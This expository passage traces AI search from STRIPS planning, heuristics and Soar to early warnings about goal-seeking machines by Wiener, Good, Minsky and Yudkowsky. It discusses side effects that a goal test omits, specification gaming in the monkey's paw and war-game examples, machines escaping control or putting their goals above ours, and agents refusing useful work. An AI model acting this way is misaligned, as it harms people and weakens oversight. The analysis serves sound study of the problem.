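Bylander proved the other half of the result, that planning is as hard as anything in PSPACE, by turning the steps of an arbitrary computation with limited memory into operators. A fast method for solving every planning problem could therefore also quickly predict the outcome of any such computation. Planning is still PSPACE-complete when each operator has only two preconditions and two effects. The exact difficulty with one precondition and one effect was still unknown in February 2026. That month, Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues established by computer, in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, that such a problem with six facts never requires a plan of more than 39 actions.

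Bylander called his results "not encouraging" for general-purpose planning. They rule out a planner that is fast on every problem, but they show much less about the problems people want solved. Hoffmann and Nebel write in *The FF Planning System* that in almost all the standard test domains, a program can in principle find some plan in a reasonable time. These domains have the kind of pattern that Newell and Simon thought intelligence requires, and a planner has to detect it.

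### Heuristics from ignoring delete lists

Blai Bonet and Héctor Geffner's planner HSP, from the late 1990s, calculated its heuristic from the operators, so nobody had to supply one. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner FF improved on the method and outperformed every other fully automatic planner at a competition in 2000.

The trick is to cross out all the delete lists. In the simplified problem that results, facts can only accumulate. A robot that goes from the window to the corner is then in both places, and a block that moves onto another is still where it was before. No action can spoil anything, so a program can find a plan quickly. FF starts with the current facts, adds everything that any usable operator could add, and repeats this until all the goals have appeared. It then works backwards, choosing an operator for each fact it needs, and never has to reconsider a choice. The number of actions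 in this simplified plan is its estimate of the distance to the goal. (Finding the shortest simplified plan would be NP-hard, so FF settles for a reasonably short one.)

The estimate is good enough to avoid the Sussman anomaly. Suppose the robot has just moved C to the table, so all three blocks are now on it.

| Next move | Simplified plan for the rest | Estimate | Moves really needed |
|---|---|---|---|
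| A onto B | A to table, B onto C | 2 | 3 |
| B onto C | A onto B | 1 | 1 |

The estimate in the first row is too low because, in the simplified problem, A is still on B after the robot moves it to the table. The second row still has the lower number, so the planner correctly puts B on C without any rule about the order in which to build towers.

The heuristic is weakest where actions are irreversible. Because it ignores deletions, its estimate does not reflect in advance that using up the last of the fuel will make the goal unreachable. FF's fast search could run into such dead ends, and the program then restarted with a slower, more thorough method.

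### A vase in the way

STRIPS accepts a plan if the goal is true at the end of it, whatever else the plan changes. Suppose a vase stands on the floor between the corner and the doorway. Pushing the box straight across breaks the vase, so that action has "vase intact" on its delete list and "vase broken" on its add list. The robot can avoid the vase by pushing the box to the window first and then to the doorway.

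| Route of the box | Actions | Facts at the end | Goal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the doorway | 4 | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open, vase broken | Passes |
| By way of the window | 5 | Robot in room 2, box in room 2, door open, vase intact | Passes |

Both plans put the box in room 2, and the test checks nothing else. The vase will not affect the choice between them, which most likely depends on a preference for short or low-cost plans. When choosing what to work on next, STRIPS took into account the cost of the operators so far, which favors the straight push. The program correctly predicts that the vase will break, so a more accurate model of the room would not prevent it. The planner also has no goal of breaking the vase. If the route by the window were shorter, the vase would survive, equally by accident.

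A person could add "vase intact" to the goal, and then only the longer plan would pass. But the room may also contain a rug and a sleeping cat, and each would need its own entry. The protection also fails if whoever wrote the push operator left "vase intact" off its delete list. By the STRIPS assumption, the program then still counts the vase as intact after the push, so it accepts the straight push even though the real vase would break.

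Watching the robot at work would not necessarily help either. Shakey's actions often had unexpected results, so Fikes and Nilsson wrote a program to monitor the execution of its plans. After each action, the program checked the facts that the remaining steps depended on, and it called for a new plan if it could not continue or resume the old one. Once the box has reached the doorway, the remaining steps depend on the robot and the box being there and the door being shut, so the program would not interrupt the plan even if the camera picked up pieces of the vase on the floor.

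The same indifference did no harm in GPS's self-contained puzzles, but a robot acts in a real room containing many things that nobody thought to mention.

### Weld and Etzioni's constraints

Weld and Etzioni (1994) took up this problem in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. In another, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90% deletes irreplaceable files that have no backup.

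One remedy would be to give the planner a utility function, which scores every outcome on the damage done as well as the goal. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni decided against this because the planner would have to search for the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every plan. They kept the rule that any plan meeting the requirements is acceptable, and added two kinds of requirement.

The constraint dont-disturb(C) forbids the planner from making C false at any point in the plan if C was true at the start. Because the planner does not have to repair existing violations, an agent that does nothing satisfies every dont-disturb constraint, so the constraints cannot contradict one another. The weaker constraint restore(C) requires only that C be true again at the end. The goal takes priority over a restore constraint but not over a dont-disturb constraint, so the agent must refuse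 an order it cannot carry out safely.

To enforce dont-disturb, the planner compares the effects of each new action with every constraint before it adds the action to the plan. If an effect might violate a constraint, the planner has four options:

- It can disavow the problem if the effect was already true at the start, as when the vase was broken to begin with.
- It can confront the effect if the harm depends on some condition. If the push breaks the vase only when the vase is on the floor, the planner adds the subgoal of putting it on a shelf first.
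- It can evade the violation if the constraint leaves another way to satisfy it. One of Weld and Etzioni's constraints requires every file either to exist or to have a copy on tape, so the planner can copy a file to tape before deleting it.
- It can refuse the action and look for another, such as pushing the box by way of the window.

The planner first finds a safe way to reach the goal, then adds cleanup goals for the restore constraints. In the box example, the door starts shut and ends open, so restore(door shut) would have the robot shut it, provided it has an operator to do so.

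Each safety check takes little computation, because the work grows only with the number of effects and the length of the constraint. Refusing actions can make the search as a whole easier by leaving fewer branches to explore, but it can also make it harder by removing the short solutions, so that the planner has to search much deeper or never stops. Cleaning up can fail because the planner ignores tidiness while it decides how to reach the goal, so it may choose an action whose mess nothing can undo when another action would have made no mess. Reconsidering those choices could mean trying every way of reaching the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they studied, partly, they thought, because most actions in kitchens and on computers are reversible.

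Someone still has to specify that the vase needs protection, because protecting everything doesn't work. A dont-disturb constraint on every fact would forbid the robot to move. A restore constraint on every fact would let the robot work and then return it to the window with the door shut behind it, but the vase would be broken, because the planner considers restoration only after it has chosen the push. The safety check also relies on the operators' lists of effects, so it misses any harm that those lists omit.

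Weld and Etzioni acknowledged that they had raised more questions than they answered, and asked whether constraints like these were the right way to represent harm. Some goals legitimately use things up, as making an omelet uses up eggs, but requiring the planner to use as little as possible could again force it to compare every plan. They had also assumed that the agent has complete and correct information and that only its own actions change the world. The second half of Asimov's law, which forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, looked even harder. An agent that tried to obey it without complete information might turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

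## Soar, a general agent built around search

STRIPS did one job for Shakey, which was to plan how to reach a goal that a person gave it. In the early 1980s Newell began working with two younger researchers, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, on a program that would handle everything an intelligent agent does, from acting on habit to solving unfamiliar problems. *SOAR* (Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1987) described the program and traced its ancestry directly to the Logic Theorist and GPS.

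Soar is a cognitive architecture, meaning the machinery that stays the same whatever task an agent is doing. Knowledge about particular tasks is added separately, as rules. Soar's designers proposed that problem spaces are the basic unit of all goal-directed behavior, so that every task is a heuristic search. In their view, even following a familiar recipe is a search, in which the agent knows the right operator at every step. Newell and Simon had described school algebra in the same way.

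### How Soar chooses an operator

Soar's rules have an "if" part and a "then" part. When the "if" part matches the contents of working memory, which holds the current goal and situation, the rule fires and adds something to that memory. In many rule-based programs each rule is an action, and the program has to pick one rule at a time. In Soar all the matching rules fire together, and most of them only contribute advice about what to do. A decision takes four steps:

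1. Some rules propose operators that suit the situation.
2. Other rules add preferences, such as "reject this one", "this one is better than that one" or "these two are equally good".
3. When no more rules match, a fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects an operator. A rejected operator is out, however many rules favor it.
4. Further rules apply the selected operator, which changes the situation, and the cycle starts again.

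The fixed procedure contains no knowledge of any task, so it can fail. The preferences may not distinguish between the remaining operators (a tie), or they may contradict one another (a conflict). The rules may reject every candidate, or nothing may change, for instance because no rule can carry out the selected operator. Soar's designers called each of these an impasse.

Soar responds to an impasse by creating a subgoal to resolve it. The subgoal has its own problem space, where the agent goes through the same cycle and may reach further impasses. GPS created subgoals when it could not apply an operator, but Soar can create one for any decision, including how to conduct the search. It drops the subgoal as soon as it can make the original choice. For example, if two operators are tied and the agent finds a reason to reject the first, it never examines the second.

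### One impasse and the rule it produced

Laird and his co-authors illustrated this with the eight-puzzle, in which eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame with one blank space.

| | Start | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Top row | 2, 8, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Middle row | 1, 6, 4 | 8, blank, 4 |
| Bottom row | 7, blank, 5 | 7, 6, 5 |

Three tiles can move into the blank, so Soar's rules propose three operators. If no rule ranks them, the tie is an impasse, and Soar creates a subgoal to choose among them. The operators in this new problem space evaluate moves. Soar has no rule that evaluates a move directly, so it reaches a second impasse and creates a second subgoal, in which it tries the move on an internal copy of the board. A rule then scores the result: 1 if the tile has moved into its final place, −1 if it has left its final place, and 0 otherwise.

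| Move | Before | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tile 6 down | Out of place | In place | 1 |
| Tile 5 left | In place | Out of place | −1 |
| Tile 7 right | In place | Out of place | −1 |

Other rules turn these scores into preferences. Moving tile 6 is better than either alternative. This breaks the tie, and Soar makes that move.

Doing this at every position amounts to hill climbing, a weak method that always takes the step with the best immediate score. The method followed from a rule for scoring positions and a rule for preferring higher scores, and nobody had programmed it as a procedure. Soar's designers reproduced many other weak methods, including means-ends analysis and alpha-beta pruning, by adding a few rules of this kind.

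Soar then learns from the subgoal by a process called chunking. It starts from the result and traces back through the rules that produced it until it reaches facts that were there before the subgoal began. Those facts become the conditions of a new rule, and the result becomes its action. Soar also replaces particular objects with variables. In plain English, the rule from tile 6 is:

- If the task is the eight-puzzle, and the agent is evaluating a move that slides a tile into the blank, and the blank is where that tile belongs, then score the move 1.

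The rule does not include the number 6, because nothing in the subgoal depended on it, so it works for any tile. The next time Soar evaluates such a move, it has the score without looking ahead. Soar also learns rules from the subgoal of breaking the tie. These rank one move above another directly, so the tie does not come up again. Some later systems similarly train a neural network to imitate the results of a search.

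In one eight-puzzle problem, Soar examined 20 states without learning and 15 with learning on, because rules it learned from the early moves helped with the later ones. When it repeated the problem, it examined 10. When it had instead practiced on a different eight-puzzle problem, it examined 16.

Chunking is general because a learned rule ignores everything the subgoal did not examine, but this can also make the rule too general. Suppose a Soar robot worked out in a subgoal that it should push a box straight to the doorway, without checking for a vase in the way. The resulting rule would apply whether or not there was a vase. Laird and colleagues pointed out that flaws in a scoring formula also pass into the learned rules, and that their 1987 program could not recover from rules that were too general. Correcting the formula afterward is not enough, because the agent no longer uses it in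 the situations the rules cover.

### Configuring computers and flying aircraft

Puzzles were a weak test of an architecture for general intelligence. A harder test was the task performed by R1, a program that Digital Equipment Corporation used to work out how the parts of a customer's computer should fit together. R1 had about 3,300 rules and searched as little as possible. Soar's designers built a version called R1-Soar, which eventually covered about a quarter of R1's functions. They first gave R1-Soar only the task's basic operations, then added a few rules about which operations to prefer. The table shows how many decision cycles R1-Soar needed for one small order.

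| Added preference rules | Without learning | While learning | Same order again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 |

Two rules removed 86% of the work, which is good evidence for Newell and Simon's view that a little knowledge can replace a lot of search. Soar could also learn such rules itself, although it needed 59 to match the ten that people had written. The result in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the program was repeating an order it had just completed.

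A test of a larger version of the program on 15 different orders is a better measure of how far the learning carried over. The first round of learning reduced the number of decisions by 14% on average, mostly because of what the program learned within each order. Rules learned from one order made little difference to the next, and some sent the search down a wrong path.

In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell proposed Soar as a candidate for a single theory of the human mind, to replace separate theories of abilities such as memory and problem solving. He matched its parts to the timing of human thought: roughly a hundredth of a second to retrieve something from memory, a tenth of a second to choose and apply an operator, and a second or more for work in a subgoal. He also listed conditions that a mind has to meet. Laird (2022), in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture*,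 reviews nine of them. Newell thought Soar met six, including operating in real time and learning from experience, but failed on language, life in a community and self-awareness.

The largest programs built in Soar simulated military pilots. TacAir-Soar, developed from 1992 to 1997, could fly every kind of mission that US fixed-wing tactical aircraft flew. Its simulated pilots communicated in standard military language and could change their missions in flight. According to the company SoarTech, TacAir-Soar flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, a continuous 48-hour training exercise. This showed that an agent built on problem spaces could act in a changing environment for days, which neither GPS nor STRIPS had attempted. The exercise was weaker evidence for general intelligence, because the program has more than 8,000 rules and people had to work out what a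 pilot needs to know.

### Learned rules that slow the agent down

A learned rule saves a search but also adds work, because Soar has to keep checking whether the rule applies. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, measured both effects on eight small tasks. In the table's last column, a number below 1 means that Soar spent more time matching rules after learning than before.

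| Task | Reduction in steps | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 times | 0.25 |
| Two queens | 5.2 times | 0.32 |
| Path on a grid | 13.5 times | 0.85 |
| Eight-puzzle | 6.5 times | 0.99 |
| Farmer crossing a river | 11.1 times | 5.0 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times | 5.2 |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times | 5.2 |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times | 10.3 |

Learning reduced the number of steps in every task, but in the magic square, a number puzzle, just five learned rules made the whole run four times slower.

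The grid task shows why. An agent has to find a path between two points, and it learns a rule that applies whenever a path of a certain length connects them. To check the rule, Soar's matching program follows every possible path of that length. With four directions at each of six steps, this means 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,460 partial matches. The search has moved into the matching program, which always looks for every match and cannot use heuristics, such as the preferences that might have helped the agent find its original path quickly.

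Milind Tambe and his co-authors proposed limiting how rules can describe a situation. In the original version, a point on the grid is "connected to" four others, and the matcher has to try each. In the restricted version, each link has its own name, such as "above" or "right", so the matcher has only one to follow. A rule for a six-step path then needs only six partial matches, but it covers only one sequence of directions. On a large grid, Soar would need 49 such rules to cover every point that six steps can reach. Checking all 49 takes 294 partial matches, still far fewer than the 5,460 in the original version.

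The researchers found rules that took a lot of computation to use in only four of several dozen tasks, those at the top of the table, so the problem does not explain much of Soar's later history. But it undermines the idea that an agent can always get faster by storing what it has worked out.

### Why Soar did not become the main road

Supplying Soar with knowledge was a more serious difficulty. In 1987 its designers expected the program to acquire knowledge of tasks from the outside world one day, but at the time they put that knowledge in themselves. Chunking did not solve this, because by itself it only makes an agent faster at reaching conclusions that its existing knowledge already supports. A robot would need another source of information to learn what a cup looks like or that people object to broken vases.

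People also had to choose the representation, as they had for GPS. In one experiment, Soar learned a complete set of move sequences for solving the eight-puzzle. It needed 112 rules when the puzzle was represented as a plain grid of tile numbers, but 61 when the representation described how tiles stood in relation to one another and to their goals. Those 61 rules also worked for new goal positions. The researchers, rather than Soar, had found this second representation, which made it easy to ignore irrelevant details.

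Perception made this worse because Soar works mainly with symbols, such as "block 2 is on block 1", and something has to turn a camera image into symbols first. Later versions added a system for handling images and spatial layouts, but Laird acknowledges that Soar still has no general way to learn new perceptual categories.

Neural networks trained on large amounts of data eventually supplied much of what Soar lacked. Language models, for example, learned ordinary language and a great deal of common sense from text. Someone usually had to write more rules or teach a Soar agent to make it know more, whereas developers of neural networks could add data and computing power. This is probably the main reason research on general AI took a different approach from Soar's. It is evidence against building sources of candidates and tests by hand, but much weaker evidence against search, which worked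 well in R1-Soar once the system had the right knowledge.

Soar's defenders can reply that many of its strengths are still useful. Laird reports that researchers have used it in more than 20 kinds of real robot, that some agents have run for 30 days without interruption, and that an agent can make a decision in about 50 milliseconds even with millions of items in memory. Rosie, a Soar agent that takes instruction in a restricted form of ordinary English, has learned more than 60 games and puzzles. It learns the goal, the legal moves and the ways to fail from a person's explanation, without thousands of examples.

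Laird also argues that Soar can combine learning with fixed knowledge more safely than an agent that learns everything from reward. Soar has long included reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices according to the rewards that follow. Learned values affect a choice only when the other preferences leave it open. A programmer can therefore write a rule that rejects any move leading to a collision, and no amount of reward will override it. But like Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint, such a rule covers only dangers that somebody has thought of.

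Laird thinks Soar has eight of the 15 capabilities he considers important for a humanlike agent, has five others in part, and lacks a sense of self and common sense. After 40 years of work on it, he writes, "it feels like there are essential elements that are still missing". He suspects that he and his colleagues too readily took a few successful examples as proof of a general ability. He is most concerned that Soar agents cannot start with basic knowledge and build on it by themselves. Even Rosie does not get very far without close human guidance.

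### From Soar to language model agents

Soar's design has outlasted the hope that Soar itself would become a general intelligence. In 2017 Laird, Christian Lebiere and Rosenbloom proposed the Common Model of Cognition, an outline of what they thought humanlike minds have in common, based on similarities between Soar and two other architectures, Sigma and ACT-R. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that ACT-R's developers mainly wanted to model human behavior, while Soar's wanted to build capable agents. The two projects arrived at similar structures despite these different aims, which is some evidence for the outline, although their developers had long known one another's work.

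The same structures have reappeared in software that uses a language model to carry out tasks. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers and colleagues, 2023) uses Soar as a leading example in setting out a framework for such agents, usually called CoALA. CoALA gives an agent a working memory and separate long-term stores for facts, experiences and skills. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes its decision process as proposing, evaluating and selecting actions, which closely follows Soar's cycle. The main change is that a language model can propose actions in situations for which nobody has written a rule.

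Some of Soar's mechanisms have carried over less well. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) likens the way CoALA breaks problems down to Soar's subgoals, but notes that CoALA prescribes no formal mechanism for chunking. A CoALA agent may save what it learns from a hard problem, but Soar does so automatically. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference on agent memory and criticizes it for not specifying different ways of updating facts and experiences. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, whereas the memory of being corrected by a user can fade once the agent has learned the lesson. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) treats the older architectures as a catalog of control mechanisms for today's agents, and lists Soar's impasses as a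 way to handle an unresolved choice.

Other researchers keep Soar and use language models to supply its knowledge. James Kirk, Robert Wray and Laird proposed language models as a source of knowledge for cognitive agents, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) uses them to turn ordinary language into Soar rules. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (November 2026) examined how well language models translate models written for the two architectures. If language models become reliable at this work, people will no longer have to write each rule by hand, but they will still have to check that the rules do what they should.

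## Wiener, Good and Minsky on machines that choose their own means

Some of the best-known early warnings about goal-seeking machines come from the mathematicians Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, writing in the 1960s, and from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research at MIT, writing in the 1980s. In the search picture, an intelligent system acts by generating options and testing their results against a goal. Their texts document some of the links by which this picture passed from early search programs to the three writers, and from them to later writers on AI risk, but other apparent links are only resemblances.

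### Wiener's checkers machine and the monkey's paw

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued against the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main evidence was IBM's work on checkers-playing programs.

Wiener wrote that a checkers player who tried to consider every move, every reply and every reply to that would face "an impossible task". Playing this way might not even be the best policy, because the opponent has limits too. Admiral Nelson could be bold because he knew that the fleets he faced were inexperienced, and he would have lost that advantage if he had assumed a perfect enemy.

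A simple game-playing machine scores moves with a fixed formula like Shannon's. A learning machine also stops periodically to review past games and work out which weights for the factors in its formula best fit the games that were won. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had supplied the factors but not the final weights. Wiener concluded that such machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

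This is still search on a small scale, in which the rules of the game generate moves and the formula tests them. Wiener's article therefore has a documented link to game-playing search programs, but he mentions neither Newell nor Simon.

Wiener then turned from checkers to war, arguing that learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles. Since nobody could train them on real nuclear wars, they would have to learn from war games with artificial rules for victory. He compared the danger to several other cases, some from folklore and fiction.

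| Example | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The sorcerer's apprentice | Carry water | The broom goes on until the boy nearly drowns |
| A bottle factory | Maximize production | The owner goes bankrupt with a mass of unsalable bottles |
| The monkey's paw | Bring £200 | The wisher's son dies in a factory accident, and the company sends £200 |
| A war game | Win by the rules | The machine wins on points and the country is destroyed |

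These cases illustrate two different dangers. The broom and the factory do what they were told, by the expected method, but for too long. A machine can fail in this way without any power of choice. The paw is different because the wish left open how the money should arrive, and the wisher would never have agreed to the method. The war machine likewise looks for a strategy that scores well, and the score leaves out national survival. In planning terms, the £200 is the goal test, and the son's life, like the vase the planning robot broke, is something the test omits.

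Wiener's remedy was that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". Writers on AI risk still quote this advice.

The condition about interference matters as much as the advice. The machines Wiener describes are dangerous partly because they are so fast that their makers may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. An off switch would not solve this, because the operator may not know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has healthy muscles but falls over because he cannot feel where his legs are.

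### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic", he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He denied that a machine has a will and said that, malfunctions aside, nothing comes out of it that has not gone in. Its apparent intentions, he argued, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

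This has some force against the part of Wiener's article that compares intelligent machines to slaves. Wiener argued that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together, and he gave the example of clever Greek slaves who must have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own before anyone bought them, whereas a checkers program has none, and Wiener gave no reason to think that it would acquire them by playing better.

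Samuel's argument is much weaker against the monkey's paw, which can do harm without a will of its own. Even if every intention in a machine comes from its programmer or follows from the programmer's rules, the programmer may have no idea what those rules will lead to. A subgoal set up by GPS is exactly a subsidiary intention in Samuel's sense, and people wrote GPS because they did not want to work out all the subgoals themselves. In the story, the father wished for £200, and his son's death was the means of granting the wish.

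Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) complained of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that machines threaten people only by embodying human stupidity. In a draft, he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

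By this point the dispute is largely about blame. Wiener's bottle factory makes too many bottles because its owner gave a bad instruction, which is a human failing. Samuel could hold the owner responsible and still agree that the factory would overproduce. The more important disagreement is over whether good programmers can foresee enough of what their rules imply. Samuel's own program, with weights that nobody had chosen by hand, was better evidence for Wiener's view than for Samuel's.

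### Good's neural machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that people would never need to invent anything else, so long as the first machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

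This argument does not depend on how the machine thinks, provided that it is good at designing machines. The machine might search, recognize patterns or use a method nobody has thought of. The argument therefore neither requires nor supports the view that thinking is search.

Unlike Newell and Simon, Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Much of his essay develops a theory of memory and meaning adapted from the psychologist Donald Hebb, who had proposed that brain cells that are active together become linked into assemblies. Good thought the machine would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, and that teaching it would be like teaching a child. He also thought its designers might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because a well-designed network would largely take care of that.

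One reason Good preferred networks was that the human cortex has, by his estimate, about five billion neurons that can all work at once. He thought computers might come to send pulses a million times faster than the brain, but that this would probably not make up for doing so few things at a time. He suggested building the artificial neurons with tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons would be connected if they used nearly the same frequency, and reinforcement would improve the tuning. An ordinary computer alongside the network could handle operations that were easier to formalize.

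Good had already lectured at IBM six years earlier on perceptrons, an early type of neural network, in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). He was interested in chess programs, which he thought shed light on AI without being too hard to write. But he said human memory is so impressive because of recall, the ability to find the right item among millions. This is closer to the recognition that Newell and Simon later proposed as a substitute for search than to search itself.

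Good is therefore a poor source for the picture of AI as search, although he is an important one for the fear of losing control. His essay also expresses great hopes, opening with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He valued one at a "megakeynes", a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, while admitting that "the sign is uncertain".

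### Minsky on surprising programs and dangerous servants

The clearest link between heuristic search and the later warnings is in two texts by Minsky. In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Minsky answered people who thought a computer could only follow orders. The earliest programs were lists of commands, and the programmer had to imagine everything the program would do from moment to moment. In GPS, the difference between the current state and the goal determined which rule applied, so nobody had to plan the sequence in advance.

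Minsky credited this and related ideas with opening a period in which programs found solutions that their programmers had not foreseen. A person could tell such a program what sorts of things to try without knowing which would work. Minsky presented this as an achievement and a reply to the skeptics. The drawback he mentioned was that a program that always moves toward its goal may get stuck, just as someone climbing a hill in the dark by always going upward may end up on a minor peak.

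Two years later he described a more serious drawback in an afterword to *True Names*, a story by Vernor Vinge in which people control a computer network through the imagery of magic. In the "Society of Mind" version of the afterword, Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing procedures step by step. They would express their intentions, perhaps by gestures or examples, and programs that understood those intentions would write the code.

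Minsky thought it was always dangerous to leave "the choice of means" to a servant, whether or not we have programmed it. The more methods the servant can choose from, he argued, the more we expose ourselves to accidents, and we may not learn that it has misinterpreted our goals until it is too late to turn back. His examples were Faust, the sorcerer's apprentice and the monkey's paw.

Quotations of this passage need care because the version now on the web, *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, is dated October 1, 1984 but carries a note that Minsky had considerably revised it. He cut the remark about whether we program our servants, for example, and added the sentence "Our goals themselves are ambiguous". The warning about the range of methods is also in the older file, so the idea dates from 1984, although the smoother wording may not. Even the older file may differ from the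 printed afterword.

The two texts describe programs that choose among far more sequences of steps than anyone could check beforehand. The first text treats this as a strength because it makes the programs useful, and the second treats it as a danger because a program's choice may be an unpleasant surprise.

Minsky's rule is less convincing as a claim about how much harm a servant does. The box-pushing robot could avoid breaking the vase only because it had a second route. A wider choice of means always makes a servant harder to predict, but whether the servant does more harm as a result depends on how it chooses.

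The link between the texts is an inference, but a strong one, because they have the same author and are only two years apart. The passage on wishes mentions neither GPS nor Wiener, who had used two of the same stories. Minsky may have remembered Wiener's article, or he may have thought of the most famous stories about wishes that go wrong.

Wiener wrote as if people have a purpose they really desire and need only convey it accurately. Minsky thought this was self-deception, because nobody has a pure set of wishes that only needs to be expressed better. He suggested that if a genie offered us three wishes, we would be tempted to ask it first what we want most. He thought the ultimate risk would come when people, partly to avoid the effort of working out their own desires, built goal-achieving programs that could increase their own powers. The slightest careless mistake in the design might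 then lead such programs to put their goals ahead of ours.

### What Yudkowsky kept and what he rejected

Good's argument can be traced to later writers through citations. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the most influential writers on AI risk, cited Vinge's essay in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). That paper also cites Newell and Simon's work on GPS, mainly to criticize it, but does not cite Wiener.

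Yudkowsky thought that traditional AI had tried to build the top layer of a mind without the layers beneath. A program might store the word "hamburger" as a bare token linked to other tokens. If someone randomly renamed every token, nobody could work out whether G0025 had meant a hamburger or a chair. He compared this to researchers who do not know how addition works and try to store every sum separately, which would take eighteen billion billion entries for pairs of 32-bit numbers. He blamed many cases of the frame problem on the same mistake.

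He also criticized the idea that search is the key to intelligence. He listed search trees among several tools, including neural networks, that are useful but "not substitutes for intelligence". He thought the classical theories centered on looking for a subgoal that leads to a goal, which he considered only one of many processes in a mind.

Yet his own theory retains much of the search picture. He proposed that thoughts come from one process that suggests them and another that selects among them, much like a generator and a test. He also described an agent that predicts the effects of several possible actions and chooses the one that best serves its goals. For long or complicated actions, he preferred reasoning backward from the goal, as the Logic Theorist had done, over trying everything.

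He also noticed what a bare goal test leaves out. Finding an action that leads to a goal, Yudkowsky wrote, is not the same as "verifying the net desirability of that action", and an agent should adopt a subgoal only if it predicts no "obnoxious side effects". To measure desirability he defended, "for once", a classical definition. The total utility of an event is its intrinsic utility plus the intrinsic utility of each later event it may lead to, multiplied by the probability of that later event:

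U(e) = I(e) + Σ P(f | e) × I(f)

Suppose getting a box into the next room is worth 10, a broken vase is worth −4, and the actions are worth nothing. The straight route succeeds 95% of the time but always breaks the vase, while the longer route succeeds 90% of the time and never breaks it.

| Route | Utility if the vase counts | Utility if nobody gave the vase a value |
|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.95 × 10 − 4 = 5.5 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 |
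| Longer | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 | 0.90 × 10 = 9.0 |

The agent spares the vase if the vase has been assigned a value, but otherwise breaks it to gain half a point. STRIPS might have spared it by chance, but an agent that always chooses the highest total will sacrifice anything without an assigned value, however precious to people, for the smallest gain in something that has one.

This paper supports the view that goal-directed search and optimization passed into later writing on AI risk without the symbols, but it does not show that they came only from Newell and Simon. Utility is a concept from decision theory, which needs no problem spaces or operators, and Good had already described maximizing expected utility as a principle of rationality in 1965. He added that a reasoner must also allow for the effort of handling information, including the effort of theorizing. Newell and Simon had also started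 from a limited capacity to process information, but they concluded that a problem solver usually has to settle for less than the best solution.

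## The Outcome Pump, the paperclip maximizer and AIXI

Some of the best-known thought experiments about AI risk rely on the kind of machine that Newell and Simon set aside as irrelevant, one that can search through an unlimited number of outcomes. These thought experiments are about what the search would find if its goal test left something out.

### A device that resets time

The Outcome Pump, the simplest of these thought experiments, involves no intelligence. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes it as a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If the user connects it to a coin and specifies heads, the coin comes up heads, because the device resets time whenever it comes up tails. The laws of physics generate candidate outcomes and the device tests them. Its only limit is that it breaks down if the specified outcome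 is too improbable.

The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. An outcome's final probability is then proportional to its original probability multiplied by the probability that it doesn't trigger a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a reset probability of 99% for heads and 1% for tails turns even odds into 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

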